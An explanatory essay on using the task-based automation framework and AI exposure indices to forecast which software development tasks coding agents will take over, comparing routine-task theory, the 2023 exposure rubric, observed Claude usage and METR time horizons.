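# Forecasting which software tasks AI coding agents will take over: the task-based automation framework and where it misleads

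## The task framework and the work of software development

The task framework is a method in labour economics for explaining which work machines take over from people. It treats the production of any good or service as a set of tasks, and it assumes that firms give each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Economists developed it from the late 1990s onwards to explain how computers and industrial robots were affecting wages and occupations. They can also use it to forecast automation, and software development is a natural place to try this because developers took up AI early. The machines in this case are coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit files, run commands and tests, and work through several steps on one instruction.

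Agents already draft many code changes. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started more than 40 per cent of all pull requests on GitHub, the biggest platform for hosting code, in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main codebase. The count doesn't show what sort of work those changes contained, which is what a task-based forecast tries to predict.

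### Routine and non-routine tasks

Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, distinguishes tasks from skills. A task is a piece of work that produces output, and a skill is a worker's ability to carry out various tasks. The distinction was unnecessary in older economic models because they fixed the roles of labour and machinery. But the roles can shift, as they did at airports, where technology replaced gate agents in some tasks and helped them in others. Check-in machines took over assigning seats and issuing boarding passes, while computers let the agents find alternative flights faster.

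Autor, Levy and Murnane turned this observation into a testable theory in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). Industries and firms that adopted computers also employed more graduates, a pattern that economists called skill-biased technical change but had little explanation for. To explain it, Autor, Levy and Murnane examined what computers do. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a machine can carry out by following explicit rules that someone has written down, and complement people in non-routine problem-solving and communication. A complement is an input that becomes more valuable when another becomes cheaper or better.

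Whether a task is routine in this sense has little to do with whether it is easy or dull. Calculation is routine even when most people find it hard, and driving a truck is non-routine even though millions of people do it. Combining the routine/non-routine distinction with the one between cognitive and manual work gave four categories of task, each with its own prediction.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
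|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace people on a large scale. | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing. Computers strongly complement people. |
| Manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace people on a large scale. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

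The theory also needs routine and non-routine tasks to be imperfect substitutes. A hospital can't make up for missing diagnoses by keeping more records, or only very poorly. If it could, cheap computing would drain both kinds of work. Autor and colleagues put the assumption into a small production model:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} \, L_N^{\beta}$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ and $L_N$ are routine and non-routine labour, $C$ is computer capital, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production relies on non-routine work. Computers and routine workers add together inside the bracket, so no employer pays a routine worker more than the price of computing that would do the same job. When that price falls, the routine wage falls by the same amount. Non-routine labour multiplies the bracket, so each hour of it produces more as computing gets cheaper. A 1 per cent fall in the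 price of computing raises the non-routine wage, relative to the routine one, by about $1/\beta$ per cent, or 2 per cent if $\beta$ is one half. Workers who were nearly indifferent between the two kinds of work then move to the non-routine kind.

To test this, the three economists used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, for which examiners at the US Department of Labor had rated the work done in more than 12,000 occupations. They joined the ratings to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998 and measured each kind of task by its centile in the 1960 distribution. Between 1970 and 1998, routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 centiles and routine manual work by 4.3, after both had risen in the 1960s. Non-routine analytic work rose by 6.8 centiles and non-routine interactive work by 11.5. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest. Autor and colleagues estimate that the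 model explains 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated labour from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of the effect came from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would miss.

One of their tests comes close to showing how well the theory would have worked as a forecast. An industry whose share of routine tasks in 1960 was ten percentage points higher than another's tended to rank about 19 points higher in computer use by 1997. The tendency is clear, but the regression accounts for only a tenth of the variation between industries, so it would have been a poor guide to any single industry. The measures were also rough. Finger dexterity, for instance, stood in for routine manual work.

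### Tacit knowledge as the limit

Explicit rules mattered so much because a programmer had to tell the machine what to do in every contingency. Autor and colleagues trace this to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards; one surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a portrait of Jacquard. The computers of 2003 were much faster but still needed the same kind of instructions.

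People, though, do many things by rules they can't state. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." This kind of knowledge is called tacit. Polanyi's example is a driver's skill, which no schooling in the theory of the motorcar can replace. Driving through city traffic and reading messy handwriting on a cheque are easy for most adults, but in 2003 nobody could write a program to do either. Whether a task could be automated therefore depended on whether people could put its rules into words, rather than on how difficult, well paid or prestigious it was.

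The three economists knew of ways around this limit. A firm can simplify the surroundings until a rigid procedure is good enough, as on an assembly line. It can also automate only part of a job. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, though they didn't verify signatures or make conversation. In a footnote, the economists mention a third route, software such as neural networks that learns to recognise patterns. They set it aside because it had played little part in the computer revolution so far, which was fair in 2003. Today's coding models use this third approach, and nobody wrote down the rules by which they program.

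### The cost rule

People may keep doing a task that a machine can do if their labour is cheap enough. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which had much the same robots in Japan and India. It used them extensively in its Japanese car plants but far more sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth as high.

Later versions of the framework, which Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo developed in various combinations, put this comparison at the centre. Take any task $x$. A worker earns a wage $w$ per hour and produces $\psi_L(x)$ units of the task in that hour. A machine costs $r$ per hour and produces $\psi_K(x)$ units. The machine gets the task when its cost per unit is lower:

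$$\frac{r}{\psi_K(x)} < \frac{w}{\psi_L(x)}$$

*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), the newest full statement of the framework, allows for many groups of workers with different strengths but keeps the same rule. If technology does not yet allow a machine to do a task at all, $\psi_K(x)$ is zero and a machine will not be used however high wages are. The 2003 theory fits into this version as the claim that $\psi_K(x)$ is high for routine tasks and close to zero for the rest.

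Suppose a developer costs 90 dollars an hour and writes six unit tests (short programs that each check one piece of a larger one) in that time, so each test costs 15 dollars. Under the rule, an agent that delivers an equally good test for 4 dollars gets the work. A developer elsewhere who is just as quick but costs 18 dollars an hour writes tests for 3 dollars each and keeps the work. The agent's 4 dollars must include the human time spent instructing it and checking its output, which makes many real comparisons difficult. The wage also reflects what else the person could be doing. A senior developer may write tests faster than any agent and still hand them over because the hour is worth more on other work.

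The rule simplifies by treating worker and machine as perfect substitutes within a task, meaning that either can do all of it. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this for equipment such as robots, which can run with little human involvement, while programming and maintenance count as separate tasks that people do. For coding agents, writing the instruction and reviewing the result must likewise count as separate tasks. A forecast that omits them will underestimate the agent's cost.

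### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

When a task moves to a machine under the rule, three effects follow for workers. The displacement effect is the direct loss to the group that used to do the task, which now has fewer tasks it can be paid to do. The productivity effect occurs when cheaper production raises total output, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. The new-task effect counters displacement, as new products and methods create new work that firms give to people.

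All three appear in the wage equation that Acemoglu and colleagues derive. Leaving out a term for workers' general productivity, it is

$$w = \left(\Gamma \cdot \frac{y}{\ell}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the group's share of all tasks, weighted by how productive the group is at them, $y$ is total output and $\ell$ is the amount of labour the group supplies. The last symbol, $\lambda$, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a number for how easily one replaces another. They take it to be below 1, which means that production mostly needs all of its tasks. Displacement lowers $\Gamma$, new tasks raise it, and the productivity effect raises $y$. Suppose automation takes a tenth of a group's task share and lifts output by 3 per cent. With $\lambda$ at one half, the group's wage falls by about 14 per cent. Had output risen by 12 per cent, the wage would have gone up slightly.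 So whether automation hurts the people it displaces depends on how much better the machine is, and a machine that only just beats the worker on cost is the worst case for that worker.

The estimated effects of past technology are large. Across 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016, a 10 per cent loss of tasks to automation went with a 12 per cent fall in relative wages and an 8.2 per cent fall in hours worked per person. A 10 per cent gain in new tasks went with an 8.5 per cent rise in relative wages and a 26 per cent rise in hours. Because these figures compare groups with one another, they leave out any productivity gain that lifted everyone, so they don't show whether the groups that lost tasks became poorer in absolute terms.

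Acemoglu and colleagues warn that technology that "augments" workers, leaving the task in human hands, will not necessarily raise their wages. For example, a better drill makes a worker faster at drilling, but if customers want only so many holes, the employer needs fewer hours of drilling. The warning also applies to coding assistants that only speed up typing.

Autor describes a typical life cycle for new tasks. People do them first, because people can improvise when something unexpected comes up. As the work becomes familiar, someone codifies it, and then machines can do it. Acemoglu and colleagues list programming among the new tasks they attribute to recent technologies, so software developers have so far gained from this cycle. It is less certain that people will also be first to do the next round of new tasks when the machine is a general model.

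### From issue to release

Applying the framework to software requires a list of tasks. The platforms where developers work provide a fairly good one, because most stages of development leave a record there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) describe the usual path through these stages in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*.

The work starts with an issue, a written description of a fault or a wanted feature, under which developers discuss exactly what the software should do. When they agree, one of them takes the issue and writes the code, normally on a branch, which keeps the work separate from everyone else's. The developer bundles related changes and a short description into a commit, which the team can later reverse. When the work is complete, the developer opens a pull request to merge it into the main branch. Other developers then review the code, ask for corrections and decide whether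 the project should accept the changes. If they accept them, someone merges them. At intervals the team packages the project for users as a release, with a version number and a list of changes.

Each stage uses the output of the previous one and adds a different kind of effort. More lines of code don't by themselves make a good commit, and additional pull requests still need review. The record also has gaps at both ends of the process. *Beyond code generation* (Liffen and Holleran, 2026), a guide on GitHub's blog, includes planning and the investigation of faults in running software, but neither leaves as clear a record as a commit.

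### Three generations of tools

AI started at the lowest point on this path and has since moved along it. The first widely adopted tool, GitHub Copilot, was released in June 2022 as an autocomplete that suggested code while the developer typed. Agents that work beside the developer followed in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent searches the codebase, edits several files, runs tests and tries again, while the developer watches and approves the changes.

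Agents that work alone followed within months. GitHub released its own on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, and the agent starts up on a machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. The developer isn't involved again until there is something to review. The last two generations have since become harder to distinguish. Demirer and colleagues note that tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way, depending on the size of the task and how closely the developer follows along. They map the generations to the stages of production roughly as follows.

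| Tool | Code and files | Commits and pull requests | Projects and releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Suggests lines as the developer types | No role | No role |
| Agent beside the developer | Writes, and the developer checks | Helps the developer, for example by summarising changes | No role |
| Agent working alone | Writes, with or without a check | Produces them, with or without a check | No role |

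In the strict sense, automation means that AI does a step with no person involved, and augmentation means that a person does the step with AI or checks each AI result. Demirer and colleagues use "partial automation" for work that an agent produces and a person must review, which is augmentation under the strict definition.

Much current practice falls in that middle ground, often by design. According to Microsoft's training page *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent's pull requests start as drafts and can't merge until a person other than the developer who requested the work approves them. Firms that build their own systems set similar limits. InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a system that takes small, low-risk changes from the initial request to a draft pull request, with a cap on retries.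 A person then decides whether to merge. Agents now do some of the reviewing too, however. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47 per cent said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact share deserves some caution.

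### The forecast that follows from the routine rule

The 2003 rule gives a fairly definite forecast for this path. Machines take the work whose rules someone can write down. They took much of it long ago, when compilers began translating code and scripts began building and testing it. Next they would take the jobs that still follow a fixed pattern, such as renaming a function throughout a codebase, moving to a new version of a library, adding tests modeled on existing ones, and updating documentation to match the code. People keep the non-routine work, such as deciding what an issue should specify, tracing an unfamiliar fault, designing the structure of a system, and judging or arguing over a colleague's change. Because the two kinds of work are complements, automating the routine work makes the rest more valuable, and developers spend more of their day on it.

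Vendors' descriptions of their agents sound similar to the 2003 rule. GitHub's *Using the Copilot Coding Agent* compares the agent to a junior developer who handles "the well-defined tasks". GitHub's documentation lists uses that include test coverage, documentation and technical debt (accumulated shortcuts that make code harder to change), but the list begins with fixing bugs and adding incremental features. These tasks can be well defined, in that their goal is clear, without being routine, which would require a clear procedure. An issue can state exactly what a new feature must do and still leave open how to build it, and finding the cause of a bug requires forming and testing hypotheses, which the 2003 table classifies as non-routine.

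Autor warned in 2013 that loose definitions of tasks were already causing confusion in this literature, and "routine" is easy to define loosely. Under a strict definition, the rule implies that coding agents should be unable to do much of the work GitHub offers them for. If "routine" is stretched to cover any small, well-specified task, the rule implies that agents will take over the junior part of a developer's job but not the senior part.

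## How tasks are scored and ranked

A forecaster who uses the 2003 rule must first decide which tasks count as routine. Most recent forecasts don't use the rule. Instead, researchers have people or a language model judge whether AI could make each task on a list much faster. The result, called an exposure score, measures how far AI could perform or speed up a task, whether or not anyone uses AI for it.

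### The task lists

The tasks usually come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's successor to the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts 18,796 occupation-task pairs across 923 occupations in the current version. People who write software fall into several of these occupations, and two matter most here. Computer programmers "work from specifications drawn up by software and web developers", according to O\*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers*. There were 121,200 of them in 2024, and the government projects a decline by 2034. Software developers also work out what users need and design the system. There were 1,693,800 of them, about fourteen times as many, and their number is projected to grow much faster than average. People with the job title "software engineer" count as developers.

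The task entries are coarse. One of the 17 tasks that O\*NET OnLine lists for developers is "Develop or direct software system testing or validation procedures, programming, or documentation." A rater has to give this entry a single score, though it covers writing code, testing it, documenting it and managing other people who do all three. Another begins "Modify existing software to correct errors, adapt it to new hardware", which covers both a one-line fix and a migration that lasts months. The first entry for programmers begins "Write, analyze, review, and rewrite programs", which combines writing and reviewing, though a team separates the two when an agent drafts a change and a person approves it. The developers' list has no entry for reviewing a colleague's code. A forecast based on these lists can compare developers with paralegals, but it has little basis for predicting which part of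 a developer's week an agent will take over.

### The rubric

Most current forecasts use or adapt a scoring rule from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Raters judge whether a large language model, a system such as ChatGPT that generates text and code, would at least halve the time a person needs to do a task at the same quality. Quality counts as the same if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped.

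| Label | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone, used through a chat window, halves the time | 1 |
| E2, exposure with added software | The model alone doesn't halve the time, but software built on top of it could | 0.5 |
| E0, no exposure | Neither halves the time, or the quality drops | 0 |

The score of 0.5 reflects the extra investment the added software would need. Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50 per cent threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates. In their own trial ratings, it also roughly matched whether a model could do the core of a task. The rubric doesn't separate automation from augmentation, so a task can score 1 even if a person still does half the work.

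Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, did part of the rating themselves and gave most of the rest to annotators who had reviewed model outputs for the company. The annotators mainly rated general work activities, usually without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. An early version of GPT-4 then rated every task in every occupation. The study didn't recruit workers to rate their own occupations, which Eloundou and colleagues list as a basic limitation. This is probably less serious for software than for nursing, given where the raters worked.

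Human raters and GPT-4 chose the same label 66 per cent of the time. GPT-4's own labels matched only 76 per cent of the time when the instructions changed slightly. The ratings are weakest at separating a score of 1 from anything lower, where the correlation between human and GPT-4 ratings was just 0.22. The two agreed on this distinction for 81 per cent of tasks, but each put only about 15 per cent of tasks in the top class, and two raters who picked 15 per cent at random would agree about three quarters of the time.

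The scores also reflect the models of early 2023. Raters had to imagine a model that knew no recent facts and could take in no more than 2,000 words, too few to read a codebase, according to Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They would have counted an agent that searches a codebase and runs the tests as added software, which scores 0.5, though millions of developers can now use one without building anything. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues more generally that the validity of exposure scores "decays rapidly" as models improve. Yet much of the research that informs policy still relies on the 2023 scores, a practice *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) criticizes.

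### From scores to an index

To get a figure for a whole occupation, researchers add up its task scores and weight each one by the share of working time it takes:

$$E_k = \sum_i \pi_{k,i}\, s_{k,i}$$

Here $E_k$ is the exposure of occupation $k$, $s_{k,i}$ is the score of task $i$ in that occupation, and $\pi_{k,i}$ is the task's share of working time, with the shares adding up to 1. Mouchel and colleagues estimate the time shares from surveys in which workers told O\*NET how relevant and frequent each task is, while Anthropic's economists had the company's model, Claude, estimate them. Eloundou and colleagues gave double weight to tasks that O\*NET marks as core instead of using time. They note that ignoring a task's importance to the job gives odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

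Consider a developer whose week divides into six activities. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Activity | Share of time | Score under the routine rule | Score under the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates and boilerplate | 15% | 1 | 1 |
| Tests | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Features | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| Debugging | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Design and requirements | 15% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Review and coordination | 15% | 0 | 0.5 |
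| **Index for the job** | 100% | **0.25** | **0.85** |

The routine rule ranks updates and tests joint first and everything else joint last. The rubric ranks updates, tests, features and debugging joint first, ahead of design and review. The two forecasts therefore disagree about features and debugging, which fill 45 per cent of the week. Neither forecast can order the activities within a tie. Multiplying each score by its time share breaks the rubric's four-way tie, with features first at 0.25 and debugging second at 0.20, but this only shows where most of the exposed time lies. It doesn't give a reason to expect agents to take over features before tests.

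With an index of 0.85, the developer saves 35 per cent of the week if AI exactly halves the time for the four activities that score 1 and nobody has yet built the software that design and review would need. With that software, the saving reaches 50 per cent. The index is therefore not the share of the job that will disappear. Both estimates of time saved assume that savings on separate tasks add up, which is doubtful when each stage of the work depends on the one before.

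The index is sensitive to judgements that look minor. A forecaster who gives no credit for software that doesn't exist yet would score design and review at 0 and get 0.70, while one who gives full credit would get 1.00. If a rater in 2023 had decided that, because of the 2,000-word limit, features and debugging both needed a tool that could read the whole codebase, each would score 0.5 and the index would fall to about 0.63. Updates and tests would then be the only tasks with the top score, as they are under the routine rule. Much of the disagreement between the two methods thus comes from which model the rater had in mind.

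Economy-wide estimates show the same sensitivity. Mouchel and colleagues took the 2023 ratings and varied only the weight on tasks that need added software. With a weight of 0, 5.5 million US workers were in occupations with an index above 0.5. That number rose to 36.2 million with the usual weight of 0.5 and to 74.1 million with a weight of 1. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the choice is about how much unrealised potential should count today.

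### Earlier indices

Economists were ranking occupations by their exposure to AI well before ChatGPT. In the best-known attempt, first circulated in 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had experts label the occupations they felt sure about and used a statistical classifier to estimate the rest. They put 47 per cent of US employment at high risk of computerisation. Autor and Thompson (2026) show that figure beside later indices in *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides, and complain that economists "habitually equate" exposure with job loss. Michael Webb matched the wording of patents to the wording of tasks. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked what AI systems could do to the abilities each occupation requires. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock wrote a rubric for how suitable an activity was for machine learning. Rock later helped write the 2023 rubric,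 which uses a similar method.

None of these researchers could test a model that writes code on request, so Eloundou and colleagues checked how well the older scores predict their own 2023 scores for exposure to language models. The scores from Webb's software and AI patents and from the machine-learning rubric all rise with the 2023 scores. Felten, Raj and Seamans's index has almost no relation to them once the others are taken into account, and Frey and Osborne's has a slightly negative one. Together with wages, the older scores account for 60 to 73 per cent of the variation in the 2023 scores. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which also relies on a language model's ratings, correlates strongly with the 2023 scores and negatively with Frey and Osborne's and with Felten and colleagues'. Indices from the same period therefore tend to agree, which may only mean that their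 makers had the same technology in mind.

When Eloundou and colleagues compared their ratings under the 2023 rubric with the skills each occupation needs, programming had the strongest positive link to exposure of the eleven skills they examined. Critical thinking and science had negative links. The 2003 theory, by contrast, would have put developers among the problem-solvers whom computers complement. Occupations with more routine cognitive work still scored higher on language-model exposure, while those with more routine manual work scored lower.

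### Observed exposure

An exposure score describes what AI could do, and can be checked against how people use it. In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which counts exposed tasks only where AI is seen doing them at work and gives more weight to automated use. It is based on records of Claude use from August and November 2025, both in the chat application and by businesses that use the model through its API.

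A classifier first compares each conversation with the O\*NET task descriptions and assigns it to the nearest one, as Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, explain. Each task then gets a coverage score, which Mouchel and colleagues write out as

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[u_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge 0.5] \times a_i$$

The first bracket equals 1 if the task has at least 100 work-related uses ($u_i$) in the data and 0 otherwise. A hundred uses is about 0.0025 per cent of the traffic, so the total is roughly four million. The second bracket equals 1 only if the 2023 rubric gave the task 0.5 or more. The last term, $a_i$, is 1 if all the use is automated and 0.5 if a person always works through the task with Claude, with mixed use in between. An occupation's coverage is the average of $r_i$ over its tasks, weighted by time.

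A step can count as "automated" here even if a person is involved in it. Anthropic (2026), in a report on its usage data, counts a conversation as automated when the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little further input. The user may well read the translation afterwards.

In the invented job, suppose that updates, tests, features and debugging pass the threshold, that half of the AI use on them is automated, and that design and review fall short. Coverage is then 0.70 × 0.75, or about 0.53, compared with 0.85 under the rubric. If the developer hands over whole tasks instead of working through them with the model, coverage rises to 0.70, even though AI is involved in the same activities.

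Anthropic reported that a language model could theoretically do 94 per cent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but that Claude covered only 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 per cent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers reached 67 per cent. Coverage was zero for 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards.

The gap between 94 and 33 per cent is a poor measure of how much automation is still to come. Part of it reflects obstacles, and Anthropic mentions the limits of the models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for people to verify results. Another part comes from how coverage is calculated. Tasks that developers do alongside Claude count half, so coverage would be about 47 per cent even if developers used Claude this way for every feasible task. The records also come from one company's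 products, so they leave out work done with GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. They are also a year old, and the share of GitHub pull requests started by agents more than doubled between March and September 2026.

The 75 per cent figure for programmers also needs care. Programmers are a small occupation, so their figure barely moves the group average, which Anthropic weights by employment. Their lead may also be partly due to how the tasks are worded. When a software developer asks Claude to fix a bug, the closest match might be the developers' entry about modifying existing software or the programmers' entry "Correct errors by making appropriate changes and rechecking the program". Anthropic splits the count when two tasks are very similar, but the programmers' list consists largely of handling code, while the developers' list includes much conferring, supervising and planning. Requests from developers,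 students and hobbyists could therefore raise the coverage figure for programmers, even though few of these people work as programmers.

Scoring choices affect occupations' scores more than their ranking. Anthropic varied several of these choices, including the threshold and the weight on automated use, and found that the ranking hardly changed.

### How much the 97 per cent figure shows

Anthropic supports the 2023 scores by noting that 97 per cent of observed Claude use falls on tasks the rubric rates as feasible. Tasks scored 1 account for 68 per cent of use, and tasks scored 0 for 3 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the scores can predict where people will use AI.

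One reason is that the rubric rates so many tasks as feasible. GPT-4 gave a score of 0.5 or 1 to about 55 per cent of all tasks in the economy and to 94 per cent of computer and mathematical tasks. A developer who chose tasks for Claude at random would pick a feasible one about 94 per cent of the time, so 97 per cent is hardly better than chance for software.

Another problem is that the figure gives the chance that a task is feasible when people use AI for it, whereas a forecaster needs the chance that people will use AI for a task when it is feasible. Data from Mouchel and colleagues allow an estimate of the second. In their test sample, the 2023 rubric rated 1,863 tasks as feasible, and 257 of these, or 14 per cent, had enough Claude use to count as covered. Among the 1,863 tasks, the scores barely separate the covered tasks from the others. In a random pair of one covered and one uncovered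 task, the covered one has the higher score 54 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Tasks with a score of 1 account for 68 per cent of use but only 13.5 per cent of all tasks. This gap is weaker evidence for the score than it seems, because use is heavily concentrated. Anthropic found that in November 2025 the ten most common tasks made up 24 per cent of use in the chat application and 32 per cent of its business customers' API traffic. A few popular tasks with a score of 1, many of them probably in coding, can produce a large share of use even if the score does little to predict how much the thousands of other tasks are used.

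Observed exposure assigns zero coverage to any task that the rubric scored 0, however often people use Claude for it. Testing the 2023 scores against this measure therefore can't reveal which tasks were wrongly scored 0. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of AI exposure and working conditions, concludes that a hybrid score of this type can't serve as independent evidence of adoption.

### Comparisons with actual use

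*AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compared seven exposure measures with each occupation's share of Claude conversations, without a filter for feasibility. Across 586 occupations, the rank correlations were between 0.49 and 0.64, so the measures put occupations in roughly the right order. The ordinary correlations, which also depend on how far apart the occupations are, were only 0.22 to 0.36, so no measure explained more than 13 per cent of the variation in use. The 2023 ratings by GPT-4 had the highest ordinary correlation. Felten, Raj and Seamans's older index had the lowest, though its rank correlation was nearly as high as that of the GPT-4 ratings.

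The measures were least accurate for software. Claude use attributed to computer programmers exceeded the prediction from a composite of six indices by more than eleven standard deviations, nearly three times the gap for the next occupation. Payroll clerks and legal secretaries, whose exposure scores are high, used Claude much less than predicted. Adhikari attributes the difference to friction, because AI fits easily into the work programmers already do in text on a computer, while clerical staff often work inside rigid systems with rules about which tools they may use.

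The lead of computer and mathematical occupations in observed exposure depends partly on who Claude's customers are. According to Yin and Ogut, these occupations have 3.4 per cent of US jobs, but their tasks make up 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of enterprise ones, about nine and fifteen times their share of jobs. With that much traffic, even a fairly unusual programming task can reach the 100 uses that observed exposure requires, while an equally suitable task in an occupation that rarely uses Claude may not. The lead therefore reflects both what AI can do in software and how many software workers use Claude, and the logs alone can't separate the two. Employment studies that use the measure have the same problem.

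Surveys avoid this problem by asking a representative sample of workers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) did this for detailed occupations and tasks, and found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in adoption but far from all of it. A version posted in July put the share at about half of the variation across workers. According to a summary of the paper, at least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but at least half used it in only 40 per cent of occupations and for under 3 per cent of tasks. A score attached to a task can't explain why people who do nearly the same work differ so much in whether they use AI for it.

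Anthropic has also surveyed about 9,700 of its own users on how much of their work AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers rose with both theoretical and observed exposure, and generally fell between the two. Around 30 per cent of respondents were in computer and mathematical occupations, and all were fairly regular Claude users, so the survey can't correct for the makeup of Claude's user base. Still, it suggests that observed exposure underestimates what AI can do and that theoretical exposure overestimates it.

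Better ratings improve the ranking somewhat. Mouchel and colleagues had seven open-weight models score every O\*NET task again, imagining an AI agent of 2026 that can browse the web and use office software. Some occupations' scores changed a lot. In the version that also used news and research articles and was fitted to Claude use, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. The models gave far fewer tasks the middle score than GPT-4 had in 2023. Among the tasks that GPT-4 had rated as feasible, the new scores put a covered task above an uncovered one 64 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the version, compared with 54 per cent for the original scores, so about one pair in three was still in the wrong order.

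## Which features of a task predict that a coding model can do it

Researchers can test models on many tasks and look at what the successes have in common, instead of asking raters what AI could do. A coding model doesn't need a written procedure, which is the one feature the 2003 rule singles out. The model learns to predict text from a huge collection that includes a lot of public code, and its makers then train it on tasks by rewarding successful attempts. Few programmers could define what makes a good variable name, but millions of files contain good ones, and a model can learn from those.

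### Four meanings of "routine"

People who call a task routine may mean that it follows written rules, that it comes up often, that it is short, or that its result is easy to check. These features often go together in record-keeping or assembly work, but many software tasks have only some of them.

| Task | Follows written rules | Repetitive | Short | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a function throughout a codebase | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
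| Find the cause of a crash that a test reproduces | No | No | Often not | Yes |
| Rewrite a well-tested library in another language | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Implement a new tax regulation | Yes | No | No | Only with worked examples |
| Decide whether a requested feature belongs in the product | No | No | Yes | No |

A forecast that agents will take over "routine" work is safe for the renaming job but ambiguous for every task below it. Agents are often good at finding the cause of a reproducible crash, which isn't routine in the 2003 sense. An experienced person might make the decision about the feature in ten minutes, but an agent can't run a test to check whether it decided well.

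### Length in human time

The predictor that researchers have measured most carefully is how long a task takes a person. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses it to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then makes six separate attempts at each task, and a program scores them. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, which can be written as

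$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) calculates the horizon at any other success rate $p$ as $h\,(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$. For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, the 80 per cent horizon is 3 hours and the 99 per cent horizon is about 7 minutes. If $\beta$ is only 0.5, the 80 per cent horizon drops to 45 minutes. A firm that wants to use an agent's work without reading it therefore needs the horizon at a high success rate, which can be far shorter than the 50 per cent horizon in the headlines.

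METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Even the 80 per cent figures depend partly on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) notes that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so a model that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80 per cent horizon.

Length plausibly matters because a longer task involves more decisions, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. A model that gets each decision right 97 per cent of the time will get 20 in a row right 54 per cent of the time, and 40 in a row right 30 per cent of the time. This applies only when the decisions depend on one another. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, a migration that makes the same small edit in a thousand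 files is a short task, even if it would take a person weeks.

Horizons have grown fast. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4 a 50 per cent horizon of 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the horizon was about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that much too conservative. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to test it. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

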